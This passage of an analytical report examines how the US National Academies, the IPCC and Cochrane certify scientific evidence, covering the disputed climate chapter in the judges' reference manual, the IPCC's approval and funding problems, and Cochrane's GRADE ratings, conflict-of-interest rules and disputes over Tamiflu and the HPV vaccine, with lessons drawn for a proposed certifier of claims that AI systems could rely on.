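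Keeping a donor's money out of the opioid studies removes the most direct route for influence, but there is still reason for suspicion because an institution that hopes for more gifts has a motive to avoid offending the donor. A certifier would need a conflict-of-interest rule for its own income as well as for its experts.

### Advice that nobody commissioned

The Academies can avoid depending on a sponsor by paying for a study themselves. They did so in August 2025, after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it intended to rescind its "endangerment finding". This 2009 finding, that greenhouse gas emissions threaten public health and welfare, is the basis for federal climate regulation. The National Academies (2025) announced a fast review of the evidence since 2009 and planned to finish it in time to inform the agency's decision. They said they would give the supporting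 evidence, a level of confidence, and any areas of disagreement for each conclusion.

E&E News' *National Academies launches 'fast-track' climate review ahead of EPA rulemaking* reports that the National Academies paid for the review with internal funds and that Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the panel. The report, released in September, concluded that the 2009 finding still stood and that the evidence for it had grown stronger, according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*.

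James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, had objected before the report came out. In a letter covered in E&E News' *Republicans probe National Academies' 'partisan' climate review*, he called the decision to conduct the review "a blatant partisan act" and demanded documents. The objection is worth taking seriously because the Academies chose the question, the timing and the panel, paid for the work, and published an answer within weeks while the government was trying to reverse a policy. Someone who supported the reversal could think the Academies had become a participant in the dispute.

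The Academies' defenders could answer that the agency's timetable forced them to work quickly, and that if they advised only when asked, they could not correct a government that preferred not to ask. Bob Sussman, a senior EPA official under Presidents Clinton and Obama, said in Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* that the review met a need for independent advice. The panel was also less one-sided than the criticism suggests. Three of its 16 members had worked for the oil and gas industry, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has 'Potential Conflicts of Interest'*. The outside reviewers included Tim Gallaudet, who was acting head of NOAA during Donald Trump's first term.

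The energy secretary had selected five critics of mainstream climate science to write the government's own report. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* reports that a federal judge rebuked the Energy Department for producing it in secret, without following the transparency rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Academies' review compares well with that report on openness and balance. But Comer's complaint was largely about whether the Academies should have started a review at all, and a balanced panel does not resolve that. A certifier would regularly choose its own subjects, so it would need a published rule for choosing them, whoever was in power.

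For comparison, the German national academy, the Leopoldina, published a statement of a few pages on 8 December 2020 calling for a hard lockdown over Christmas to slow the spread of COVID-19. Chancellor Angela Merkel cited it in parliament the next day, and much of the country's retail trade closed on 16 December. Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science and a member of the Leopoldina, protested that the academy was using the authority of science to support one side of a political dispute.

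The Leopoldina had more reason to hurry than the Academies did, because infections were rising daily. But its statement went beyond evidence about infections. Whether to close schools and shops also depends on how much weight one gives to education, income and personal freedom, and the statement recorded no dissent on any of this. The American review assessed only whether emissions are harmful and left the choice of policy to others. A certifier taking the same approach would certify an estimate of how much closing shops reduces infections, but not the recommendation to close them.

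### The climate chapter for judges

The Academies' current dispute is more damaging because it concerns their own conduct. They produce the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education arm of the federal courts. The manual helps judges with scientific questions, including whether an expert's evidence is sound enough for a jury to hear. A committee of judges and scientists oversaw the fourth edition, but each chapter has its own named authors. In a consensus report, by contrast, a balanced panel has to agree on the text.

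Most of what the public knows about the drafting of the climate chapter comes from emails that the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee obtained. *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) reproduces several. On 29 December 2022, a senior adviser at the Academies invited Michael Burger to write the chapter and suggested that a 2020 law review article Burger had co-written already contained much of the material. Burger directs a climate law centre at Columbia University and works with Sher Edling, the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. He accepted the invitation and recommended two co-authors of the article, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, to write the chapter with him.

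Burger told the organisers about his role in litigation. On 6 March 2023, an official at the Federal Judicial Center replied that the overseeing committee appreciated his candour but had decided it was "inadvisable for Mike to author" the chapter. She asked Wentz and Horton to continue. She also passed on the committee's concern that the chapter should reflect how difficult it is to attribute climate change and its effects to specific sources. She warned that courts would probably argue about this subject and that bias towards a legal position might show there unintentionally.

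The safeguards had worked up to this point. Burger had disclosed a conflict, and the committee had acted on it and identified the part of the chapter most at risk. But Burger kept helping to draft and edit the chapter, "behind the scenes" as he put it. The manual, published on 31 December 2025, named only Wentz and Horton as the chapter's authors.

Complaints followed within a month. Twenty-seven state attorneys general wrote to the Federal Judicial Center on 29 January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group. News reports disagree on whether the Center removed the chapter in January or February. The Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, told West Virginia's attorney general in a letter dated 6 February that the Center had omitted it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *National Academies must strike biased climate change group* quotes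 this letter.

The Academies kept the chapter on their own website. On 19 February, 21 attorneys general wrote to Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, that the Center had removed the chapter because it was not appropriate for federal judges (Montana Department of Justice, 2026). On 5 March, in *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges*, Pielke calculated that more than 40% of the text in the chapter's sections on extreme event attribution came from the 2020 article, either word for word or with light changes. McNutt defended the Academy in *The Wall Street Journal* on 7 March.

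Republicans then targeted funding. Clark (2026), in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, reports that Republican attorneys general asked the administration in March to revoke federal grants to both organisations. In May, House Republicans asked officials to investigate whether the Academies should lose all federal funding. On 19 July, according to the Missoula Current, President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered a review by federal suspension and debarment officials, who can bar an organisation from government grants and contracts. He called the manual's climate material fraudulent, biased and misleading.

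On 7 August the Academy took the chapter off its website. The National Academies' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of how the chapter came about and said it was "not about the validity of climate science". The House committee's staff published their report, with the emails, on 30 September. The National Academy of Sciences announced the start of the review on 15 October, although a spokesperson had said in August that it should conclude by the fall. The Academy had published no result by early December. The House Judiciary Committee Republicans' *A Climate of Bias* (2026) announced a hearing for 19 November on how environmental activists influence judges.

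### Was the procedure wrong, or the science?

The critics' best evidence is the sequence of emails. A committee ruled that a lawyer's cases made him unsuitable as an author, and he then helped to write the chapter without his name appearing on it. The text also drew heavily on his earlier article in the area where the committee had feared bias. A footnote cites the article, so the authors did not hide their source, but a judge reading the footnote would not learn that the organisers had excluded the article's lead author because of a conflict of interest. Anyone defending an oil company in court would have good reason to object, even if every sentence in the chapter were correct.

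Some of the other accusations are weaker. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office complained to federal agencies that the chapter's authors had little relevant scientific expertise, but Horton is a professor of climate science. It also alleged that funders of climate litigation had paid for the chapter and that the chapter was meant to influence judges in cases worth billions of dollars. The emails that Pielke quotes support the charge that a conflict of interest was handled poorly, but they don't establish that anyone at the Academies intended to help the plaintiffs or explain how the Academies came to choose Burger.

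Wentz and Horton defended the chapter in February, before the emails became public. Mogensen's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual* reports their statement that outside scientists and judges had reviewed it extensively, using the same standards as for every other chapter. This is good evidence that the science was at least respectable. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about Burger, because a reviewer can check whether a statement about heat waves is accurate without knowing who helped write it. The House Republicans' letter in May also argued that the reviewers should have included scientists with differing views on climate science. The Academies could have met that requirement more easily in a consensus study.

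Other defenders point to political pressure. In Inside Climate News' *Scientists, Engineers and Legal Experts Condemn Partisan Attack on Scientific Reference Manual* (2026), Hank Greely, a co-author of the manual's neuroscience chapter, called the removal "absurd" and part of a partisan denial of climate change. The attorneys general and the president were also trying to defeat the lawsuits that the removed chapter might have influenced. Several critics have financial links to the industry. Hiar and colleagues found, for example, that the American Petroleum Institute gave Pielke's think tank $120,000 in 2024. The think tank says its scholars reach their own views, and anyone with both documents can check Pielke's count of copied text.

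The timing partly supports the defenders. The Academy kept the chapter online through six months of criticism, including Pielke's article, and withdrew it 19 days after the president threatened the Academy's funding. It may have learned about the emails by then and acted on them, but the public could not have known that, since the House report came out almost eight weeks later. An earlier review would have looked much more like the Academy's own decision. The threat was also far out of proportion to the fault, because it put hundreds of unrelated studies at risk over one chapter.

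None of this shows that the science was wrong. The chapter also explained basics such as the greenhouse effect, which do not depend on Burger's article. Attribution is more open to dispute, and the evidence varies with the type of event. Hiar and colleagues note that a review by the Academies a decade ago found strong evidence of human influence on heat waves and cold spells, but less certain evidence for droughts and heavy storms. The Academy's process review will not check the chapter against such findings sentence by sentence, but independent scientists could.

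The Academy nonetheless withdrew the whole chapter, which removed the material on the greenhouse effect from its website along with the disputed passages. An AI system that saw only "withdrawn" could easily infer that the contents were false, which the Academy has expressly not said. A certifier would need a separate status, preferably applied to individual passages, for material when the procedure behind it is under review and nobody has yet judged its accuracy.

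The process review could still establish who at the Academies chose Burger, whether the overseeing committee knew he had kept working on the chapter, and whether the reviewers knew how much of the text came from his article. The answers would show whether the Academies lacked a rule or failed to enforce one. Their rules for consensus panels cover in detail who may join, but this case also called for a check that someone who had stepped aside had stopped contributing. A certifier could require everyone who drafts or edits a text to sign a public list of contributors, and compare drafts with earlier publications before approving them.

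## How does the IPCC get governments to agree on a scientific text?

The National Academies try to keep sponsors away from a report once work on it has begun. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the governments that pay for the reports also approve each summary, line by line. Two United Nations agencies, one for weather and one for the environment, founded the panel in 1988 to assess research on climate change, and it does no research of its own. It has 195 member countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Hundreds of volunteer scientists write its reports.

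The panel finished its sixth assessment in 2023 and is working on the seventh. Each assessment has three main reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to limit emissions, followed by a synthesis.

### From an outline to an approved summary

Experts first draft an outline at a planning meeting, and governments agree on it. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau, a group of scientists elected by the governments, chooses among them. It looks for expertise and for a balance of regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. In August 2025 it chose 664 of 3,771 nominees for the seventh assessment.

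The authors write several drafts. Outside experts comment on the first, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the final draft of the summary. The authors have to respond to the comments, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and responses. Each chapter has review editors, who check that the authors have dealt with the comments properly but do not write the chapter.

The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors and review editors from 66 countries. It cited more than 14,000 publications and received 78,007 comments, about two-thirds of them on the second draft.

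Delegates and authors then meet, usually for a week or more, to go through the Summary for Policymakers one sentence at a time. Any delegate can object to any wording. The authors say whether the chapters support a proposed change, and they can refuse one that would make the text wrong. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating each sentence.

The authors can keep a false sentence out of the summary, but they can't force governments to keep a true one. If a government objects to a correct sentence and no rewording satisfies it, the panel usually deletes the sentence from the summary and leaves the finding in the chapter. The procedure therefore protects readers much better against errors than against omissions.

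### What "very likely" means

IPCC authors describe uncertainty with a fixed vocabulary, so that a word means the same thing in every chapter. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the current version in a 2010 guidance note. Its main likelihood terms each stand for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
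| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and authors should choose the narrowest term they can defend.

A second scale expresses confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. Together these give a level of confidence from very low to very high, although the authors use judgement and not a formula to combine them. When confidence is high and the data allow it, they can add a likelihood. (Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, makes do with a single certainty rating.)

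One sentence in the 2021 summary uses both scales. It says that hot extremes, such as heatwaves, have *virtually certainly* become more frequent and more intense across most land regions since the 1950s, and it states with *high confidence* that human-caused climate change is the main driver. The first rating means a probability of at least 99%. Temperature records are long and plentiful, and separate datasets agree, so the evidence is robust and the agreement high enough to justify that number. *High confidence* has no percentage attached, so a reader can't tell whether the scientists would have accepted odds of 80% or 99%. The chapter behind the summary does rate the likelihood of the human role, as *virtually certain* for the world as a whole and *very likely* on most continents.

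Readers also misjudge the terms that the IPCC defines with percentages. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave American volunteers sentences from the 2007 assessment and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The volunteers' answers were too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%, and letting them consult the official key did not solve the problem. Their answers also varied with their ideology and their opinions on climate change.

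Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries, using 17 languages. Someone who reads "very likely" as 70%, when the IPCC means greater than 90%, thinks the claim is at least three times as likely to be wrong as the IPCC meant. Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning. The 2021 summary nonetheless put its percentages in a footnote. A certifier could easily store the range with each claim, so that an AI system can give the number along with the word.

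### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's best-known mistake was in its 2007 report on impacts. The chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt nearly that fast.

In a letter to *Science*, Cogley and colleagues (2010) traced the claim to its sources. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental charity WWF, which had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article reporting a remark by the glaciologist Syed Hasnain. According to the chapter's next sentence, the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Those areas match the figures in a 1996 report, but that report covered all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350.

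Several reviewers came close to catching the error. One pointed out that the glaciers could not disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres, and the authors replied that they had failed to clarify this. Another mentioned research on growing glaciers in the region, and the authors said they could not get it. The Japanese government asked where the claim stood on the official likelihood scale. The authors answered that they had made appropriate revisions, but the claim stayed in. The review editors should have noticed that the replies had changed nothing.

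Government approval didn't catch the mistake either, because the claim was not in the summary. The IPCC acknowledged the mistake in January 2010, almost three years after publication. By then the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had called an Indian government paper that contradicted the claim "voodoo science", which made the correction much more embarrassing.

The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The Council reported in August 2010 that the process had been successful overall but needed reform. The panel acted on most of its main recommendations, though not always in full:

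| Recommendation | What the panel did |
|---|---|
| Adopt a strict conflict-of-interest policy for leaders, authors, review editors and staff | Adopted a policy in 2011 and set up a committee to apply it |
| Tighten the rules on unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources | Required authors to check the quality of such sources, and ruled that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid ones |
| Have authors document that they considered the full range of scientific views | Endorsed the principle, which its rules already partly contained |
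| Limit the chair and other top leaders to one assessment | Made one term the norm but allowed exceptions; Pachauri stayed until 2015 |
| Create an executive committee that includes outsiders | Created the committee without independent outsiders |

Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the conflict-of-interest committee met in February 2026, reviewed the Bureau members' updated forms, and identified no conflicts. There may have been none, or the test may be lenient. Outsiders can't tell which, because the forms are not public.

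The Council also suggested that review editors pick out the most important comments soon after a review closes, and that authors answer those in detail and the rest briefly. This seems the most useful of its ideas for a certifier. Reviewers did comment on the glacier claim, but it got through because the authors could answer a serious objection as casually as a trivial one.

### Does government approval weaken the text?

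The economist Robert Stavins argued against approval in an open letter to the IPCC's leaders after the 2014 report on limiting emissions. He had co-led the report's chapter on international cooperation. He wrote that delegates had removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable from his section of the summary, almost three-quarters of the text. He thought the result should be called a summary *by* policymakers. Governments at the same meeting also deleted graphs that sorted countries' emissions by income group.

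The delegates who objected to those graphs had an argument too. Negotiations for the Paris Agreement were under way, and a country's income group could affect what others expected of it. The emissions data did not determine how countries should be grouped. The graphs also remained in the full report. But most policymakers read only the summary, and the deleted material covered what they most needed help with, which was who emits how much and what agreements have achieved.

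Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts of the fifth assessment's summaries with the approved versions and found that government review generally made them longer rather than shorter. Approved text can also be direct. The 2021 summary opens by calling it unequivocal that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, and Saudi Arabia and Russia approved that sentence along with every other government. Someone who distrusts climate scientists might dismiss a statement by 234 of them, but it is harder to explain why a major oil exporter would agree to it if it were false.

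The best argument for giving governments a say is that once they have approved a finding, they can't easily dispute it in later negotiations. In 2023 all parties to the Paris Agreement recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting emissions by 43% from 2019 levels by 2030, a figure from the IPCC's sixth assessment. But approval commits governments fairly weakly. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming and would only "note" it, two months after the panel had approved the report's summary by consensus. Approval seems to be better at stopping governments from denying a finding than at getting them to act on it.

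Cautious wording may come more from scientists than from governments. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that scientists tend to understate climate risks because their profession values restraint and scepticism, and because a false alarm damages their credibility more than a missed warning. For example, the scientists who wrote the 2007 projection of sea-level rise could not agree on how to model the faster flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, so the headline range largely left out any future acceleration. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) later compared earlier projections with satellite data and found that the sea was rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, against a central projection of 2, while temperatures had risen about as projected.

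The glacier error was an overstatement, and a few cases can't show how often the panel understates. But if Brysse and colleagues are right about the cause, an expert panel without government involvement would also tend to understate. A certifier could counter this by requiring a statement of the plausible worst case, even when the experts can't agree on its probability.

### Six meetings without a timetable

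The seventh assessment has stalled mainly over timing, not wording. Since January 2024, governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when the three main reports should appear. The dispute concerns the global stocktake, a review of the world's progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The next one ends in late 2028.

Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three reports finished in time to inform the 2028 global stocktake, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Four schedules were still under discussion at the end of the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. Under the earliest, governments would have approved the reports in May, July and September 2028. The slowest would have kept the May date but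 moved the reports on impacts and on limiting emissions to April and July 2029.

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives the opponents' reasons. India argued that scientists from developing countries need time to participate properly, and Saudi Arabia said that overlapping reviews would overwhelm governments with few staff. The stocktake's technical phase also ends in June 2028, so two of the three reports would miss it under all four schedules. On the other side, small islands say they need the findings soon, and Hungary's delegate said in March that extending deadlines does not make the process more inclusive. Saudi Arabia and Russia export a lot of oil and would presumably not mind a stocktake without new findings on cutting emissions. That is a reason to suspect their motives, but it does not refute the argument about capacity, which Kenya and other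 African countries also make.

The disagreement then spread to the budget, because paying for particular meetings in 2027 would favour one timetable over another. The October session ended without settling either question, and its chair, Jim Skea, called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. Without an approved budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has.

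The 65th session resumed online in December. Early on the 4th, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off talks on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work could continue on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. The budget is only partial, and Skea called it a "severe compromise".

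A few governments can block the others because the panel works by consensus in practice. Its written rules are more flexible. Members must make every effort to agree, but they can vote on procedural questions and have dissenting views on a report recorded. They would no doubt disagree about whether a timetable counts as procedural. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia proposed requiring consensus for procedural decisions as well, and the Netherlands opposed any such extension.

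Governments have come to dispute even the minutes. Germany and France wanted them to record which country took which position. Saudi Arabia objected to counting speakers, and India said that under consensus it does not matter how many countries are for or against. The panel postponed approval of the minutes of three sessions. The public knows who argued for what largely because Earth Negotiations Bulletin has reporters inside the closed meetings.

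Daniela Schmidt, who helped lead a chapter of an earlier assessment, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget* that the panel give up on unanimity. It would instead announce that most countries agree and name those that are blocking. This would weaken the summaries, since Saudi Arabia's approval of a sentence is informative only if Saudi Arabia could have refused. Unanimity on budgets and publication dates, however, adds nothing to the credibility of the science. A certifier could require broad agreement on the wording of its claims while fixing its publication dates in advance and deciding its budget by majority.

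### When a member leaves

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. In practice the government had stopped taking part almost a year earlier. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports that, in February 2025, the ten staff supporting the working group on limiting emissions were blocked from IPCC work. The group's co-chair, the NASA scientist Kate Calvin, did not attend that month's session.

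About 50 American scientists are still taking part in the panel as authors and reviewers, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Calvin was back in March 2026, answering delegates' questions as co-chair. Observer organisations can also nominate authors, and a group of American universities did so when their government made no nominations. But the US government has lost its say over the next summaries, including any chance to soften them. American politicians will also find the summaries easier to dismiss because their government won't have approved them.

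The withdrawal has also cost the panel money. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions since 1988, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor. The Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia Pacific* reports that US payments averaged $1.7 million a year under President Biden and then fell to zero. According to preliminary figures from the IPCC (2026), the panel spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million, so its cash fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million.

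The missing American money would have covered only about half of that gap, so other governments are also paying too little. By mid-2026 the panel had received 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to a statement from its deputy secretary reported by the Pacific news agency PINA. South Korea and Sweden have promised to give more. But if contributions stay at the 2025 level and spending follows the usual plans, the IPCC expects to run out of cash by the end of 2028, before its last two reports would be finished on the slowest timetable.

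So far, remaining members withholding their consent have delayed the reports more than the United States' departure has. The panel's financial reserve has given it a few years to replace the American contribution, but more money would not settle the timetable. A certifier that depended on governments or AI developers for its income would need a similar reserve, and preferably a limit on the share any one of them could provide.

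The IPCC could survive on its present income by making severe cuts and holding every meeting online, which would reduce its planned spending for 2027 from 9.8 million francs to 3.1 million. But most of its money goes towards bringing people from poorer countries to meetings. Before the online session in December, more than 30 African governments warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief (*Q&A*, 2026) that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part. If every meeting were online, many of the governments already complaining about unfair procedures would have no real part in approving the IPCC's reports.

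## How does Cochrane grade evidence and handle disputes?

Cochrane, which reviews the evidence on medical treatments, gets its authority from its method, whereas the IPCC's summaries get much of theirs from the governments that approve them. Researchers founded Cochrane in 1993, and it is now a British charity with contributors around the world, most of them unpaid. Doctors and health agencies use its reviews to write treatment guidelines. Cochrane's procedure is probably the easiest existing one for a certifier to copy, because it reduces a large number of trials to short statements, each with a published rating. Four disputes show what the method can't settle.

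### From a protocol to a pooled result

Before starting a review, a Cochrane team publishes a protocol, a plan that names the patients, the treatment, what it is compared with, and the outcomes that matter. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, explain that reviewers who already know the results might choose rules that favour certain trials. They acknowledge that reviewers usually know some of the research beforehand, which is one reason to include methods experts who don't specialise in the disease.

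The team then searches several databases and trial registers. It should look for unpublished studies and studies in any language, since disappointing results are less likely to reach a major journal. Cochrane does not publish reviews by a single author. It requires two authors to screen the search results separately, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and a third resolves disagreements.

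Next, the reviewers assess each trial's risk of bias. They check whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random, whether participants knew which treatment they were getting, how many dropped out, and whether the published results leave out anything the researchers measured.

If the trials are similar enough, the reviewers pool them. A common measure is the risk ratio (RR), which is the risk of an outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, so 1 means no difference. The pooled value is a weighted average, calculated on a logarithmic scale:

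ln RR = Σ *wᵢ* ln RR*ᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 / (*sᵢ*² + *τ*²)

Here *sᵢ* is the standard error of trial *i*, which is smaller for larger trials, and *τ*² is an estimate of how much the true effect varies between trials. If *τ*² is zero, the largest trials dominate the result, and as it grows, small trials count for more. Reviewers have to choose whether to include *τ*², and the choice can change the result.

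### The certainty rating

Cochrane rates each pooled result with GRADE, a system that more than 100 organisations use, including the World Health Organization. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, describe its four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons:

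- **Risk of bias:** the trials had flaws in their design or conduct.
- **Inconsistency:** the trials gave very different results, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** the range of plausible effects is too wide.
- **Publication bias:** unfavourable trials are probably missing.

A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised studies, for example when the effect is very large.

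The review of masks by Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023), in *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, includes this row in its summary table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Medical or surgical masks against no masks |
| Outcome | Illness resembling influenza or COVID-19 |
| Risk without masks | 160 per 1,000 people |
| Risk with masks | 152 per 1,000 (134 to 174) |
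| Risk ratio | 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09) |
| Evidence | 9 randomised trials, 276,917 participants |
| Certainty | Moderate |

The 160 is the median risk in the trials' unmasked groups. Multiplying it by 0.95 gives 152, or eight fewer illnesses per 1,000 people. Multiplying it by the ends of the confidence interval gives 134 and 174, so the data are compatible with anything from 26 fewer illnesses to 14 more. The evidence rating started at high because the trials were randomised. The reviewers lowered it one level because participants knew whether they had been given masks, which could affect how they reported a cough or a fever.

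They did not lower the rating again for imprecision. Schünemann and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether the confidence interval includes both little or no effect and an important benefit. Whether 26 fewer illnesses per 1,000 is important depends partly on how much a person minds wearing a mask. Someone who thinks it is important could reasonably rate the certainty of this row low.

That would also change the wording. Cochrane reviews typically write "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty, and neither word has a percentage attached, unlike the IPCC's likelihood terms. In GRADE, moderate certainty means that the true effect is likely to be close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Two careful teams can therefore publish different sentences about the same trials, but GRADE ensures that readers can see which judgement they disagree about.

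GRADE's rules have also been hard to follow. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduces a shorter version because the guidance, spread across two decades of separate papers, had become outdated and poorly organised. A certifier would do well to keep its rules in one document from the start.

### Who may write a review

Cochrane (2020) does not let a company pay for a review of a subject in which it has a financial interest. The company's employees and owners can't be authors, and neither can anyone who personally holds a relevant patent. Other financial ties, such as speaking fees or research grants, disqualify someone from being first or last author. At least two-thirds of the team must have no such ties, up from more than half before 2020. The rules cover the three years before the team registers the review, and authors must declare payments of any size. Authors who worked on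 a trial may not extract its data, grade it or decide whether to include it. Cochrane reworded the policy in 2025 but did not change the rules.

Cochrane authors must declare relevant views they have published and any membership of an organisation with a political or ideological position on the topic, but these never disqualify them. The US National Academies also accept people with strong opinions, but try to balance them with others. Cochrane's conflict policy does not require this balance.

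The best-known evidence for the rules on money comes from Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche's *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses* (2006). They found 24 pairs of reviews, one from Cochrane and one from a journal, that compared the same two drugs for the same disease and came out within two years of each other. Drug companies had supported eight of the journal reviews. One of the eight drew no conclusion. The other seven all recommended the experimental drug without reservations, while none of the matching Cochrane reviews did.

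The estimated effects in these pairs were similar on average, so the reviewers differed mainly in how they interpreted them. For instance, two reviews of the antipsychotic drug amisulpride included the same 14 trials, and both teams of reviewers noticed a pattern suggesting that unfavourable trials were missing. The Cochrane reviewers treated the result with caution, while the industry-supported reviewers dismissed the pattern, citing the manufacturer's statement that there were no other trials.

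Eight pairs is a small sample, and all three researchers were affiliated with a Cochrane centre. A 2008 follow-up, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, matched the reviews less closely. It found that 40% of the industry-supported reviews recommended the experimental drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Company money probably affects conclusions, but these two studies don't establish by how much.

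Excluding companies doesn't remove every disagreement either. In one pair of reviews without industry support, two teams examined the same trials of drugs to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The Cochrane team strongly favoured warfarin and the other team strongly favoured antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, because they weighed the benefits and harms differently. A certifier could publish the rates of strokes and bleeding without choosing between the two recommendations.

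### Tamiflu and the unpublished trials

In 2006 a Cochrane review concluded that the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) reduced complications such as pneumonia. Governments were stockpiling the drug in case of a pandemic, and Britain alone spent £424 million on it. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that the conclusion depended on a paper that pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, only two of which had appeared in journals.

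Tom Jefferson, who led the review and later the one on masks, asked for the underlying data. Roche wanted his team to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they refused. They left the paper out of their next update and, with the *BMJ*, campaigned for the clinical study reports. These are company documents that describe a trial's plan, methods and results in detail, sometimes over thousands of pages. Roche released the full reports in 2013.

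Cochrane's new review, published in 2014, relied on those reports and found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and made nausea and vomiting more common. It found no reliable evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or serious complications. Roche disagreed. A 2015 analysis of individual patients' data in *The Lancet*, paid for by a group that had received money from Roche, found fewer admissions among people with confirmed influenza. The scientific argument continued, but the campaign had led the European Medicines Agency to adopt a policy in 2014 of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit to it.

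Cochrane's procedure didn't prevent the original mistake because two people screening published papers can miss what the papers leave out, even if they screen them perfectly. An AI system trained in 2008 would have found the claim about complications in both Roche's paper and Cochrane's review, and could have treated the two as independent confirmation. A certifier should record when several sources depend on the same data and whether anyone outside the company has seen that data.

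### The HPV vaccine and an expulsion

The next dispute took place largely inside Cochrane. In May 2018 it published a review of vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers. The reviewers pooled 26 trials with about 73,000 participants and found high-certainty evidence that the vaccines protect young women against precancerous changes. In July, Jefferson, Peter Gøtzsche and a colleague argued in a *BMJ* journal that the review had missed nearly half the eligible trials. Gøtzsche had helped found Cochrane, ran its Nordic centre, and was one of the three researchers behind the 2006 comparison of drug reviews.

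The critics also objected that most control groups had received another vaccine or an aluminium-based ingredient instead of an inert placebo. This is a fair criticism of the method, since such a trial can't detect a harm that both injections cause, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists.

Cochrane's editors checked the list of supposedly missing trials. They replied in September that the review had missed a small number of eligible trials, and that adding them made little or no difference to the main results. Later that month, Cochrane's governing board voted six to five, with one abstention, to expel Gøtzsche. Four other board members resigned in protest.

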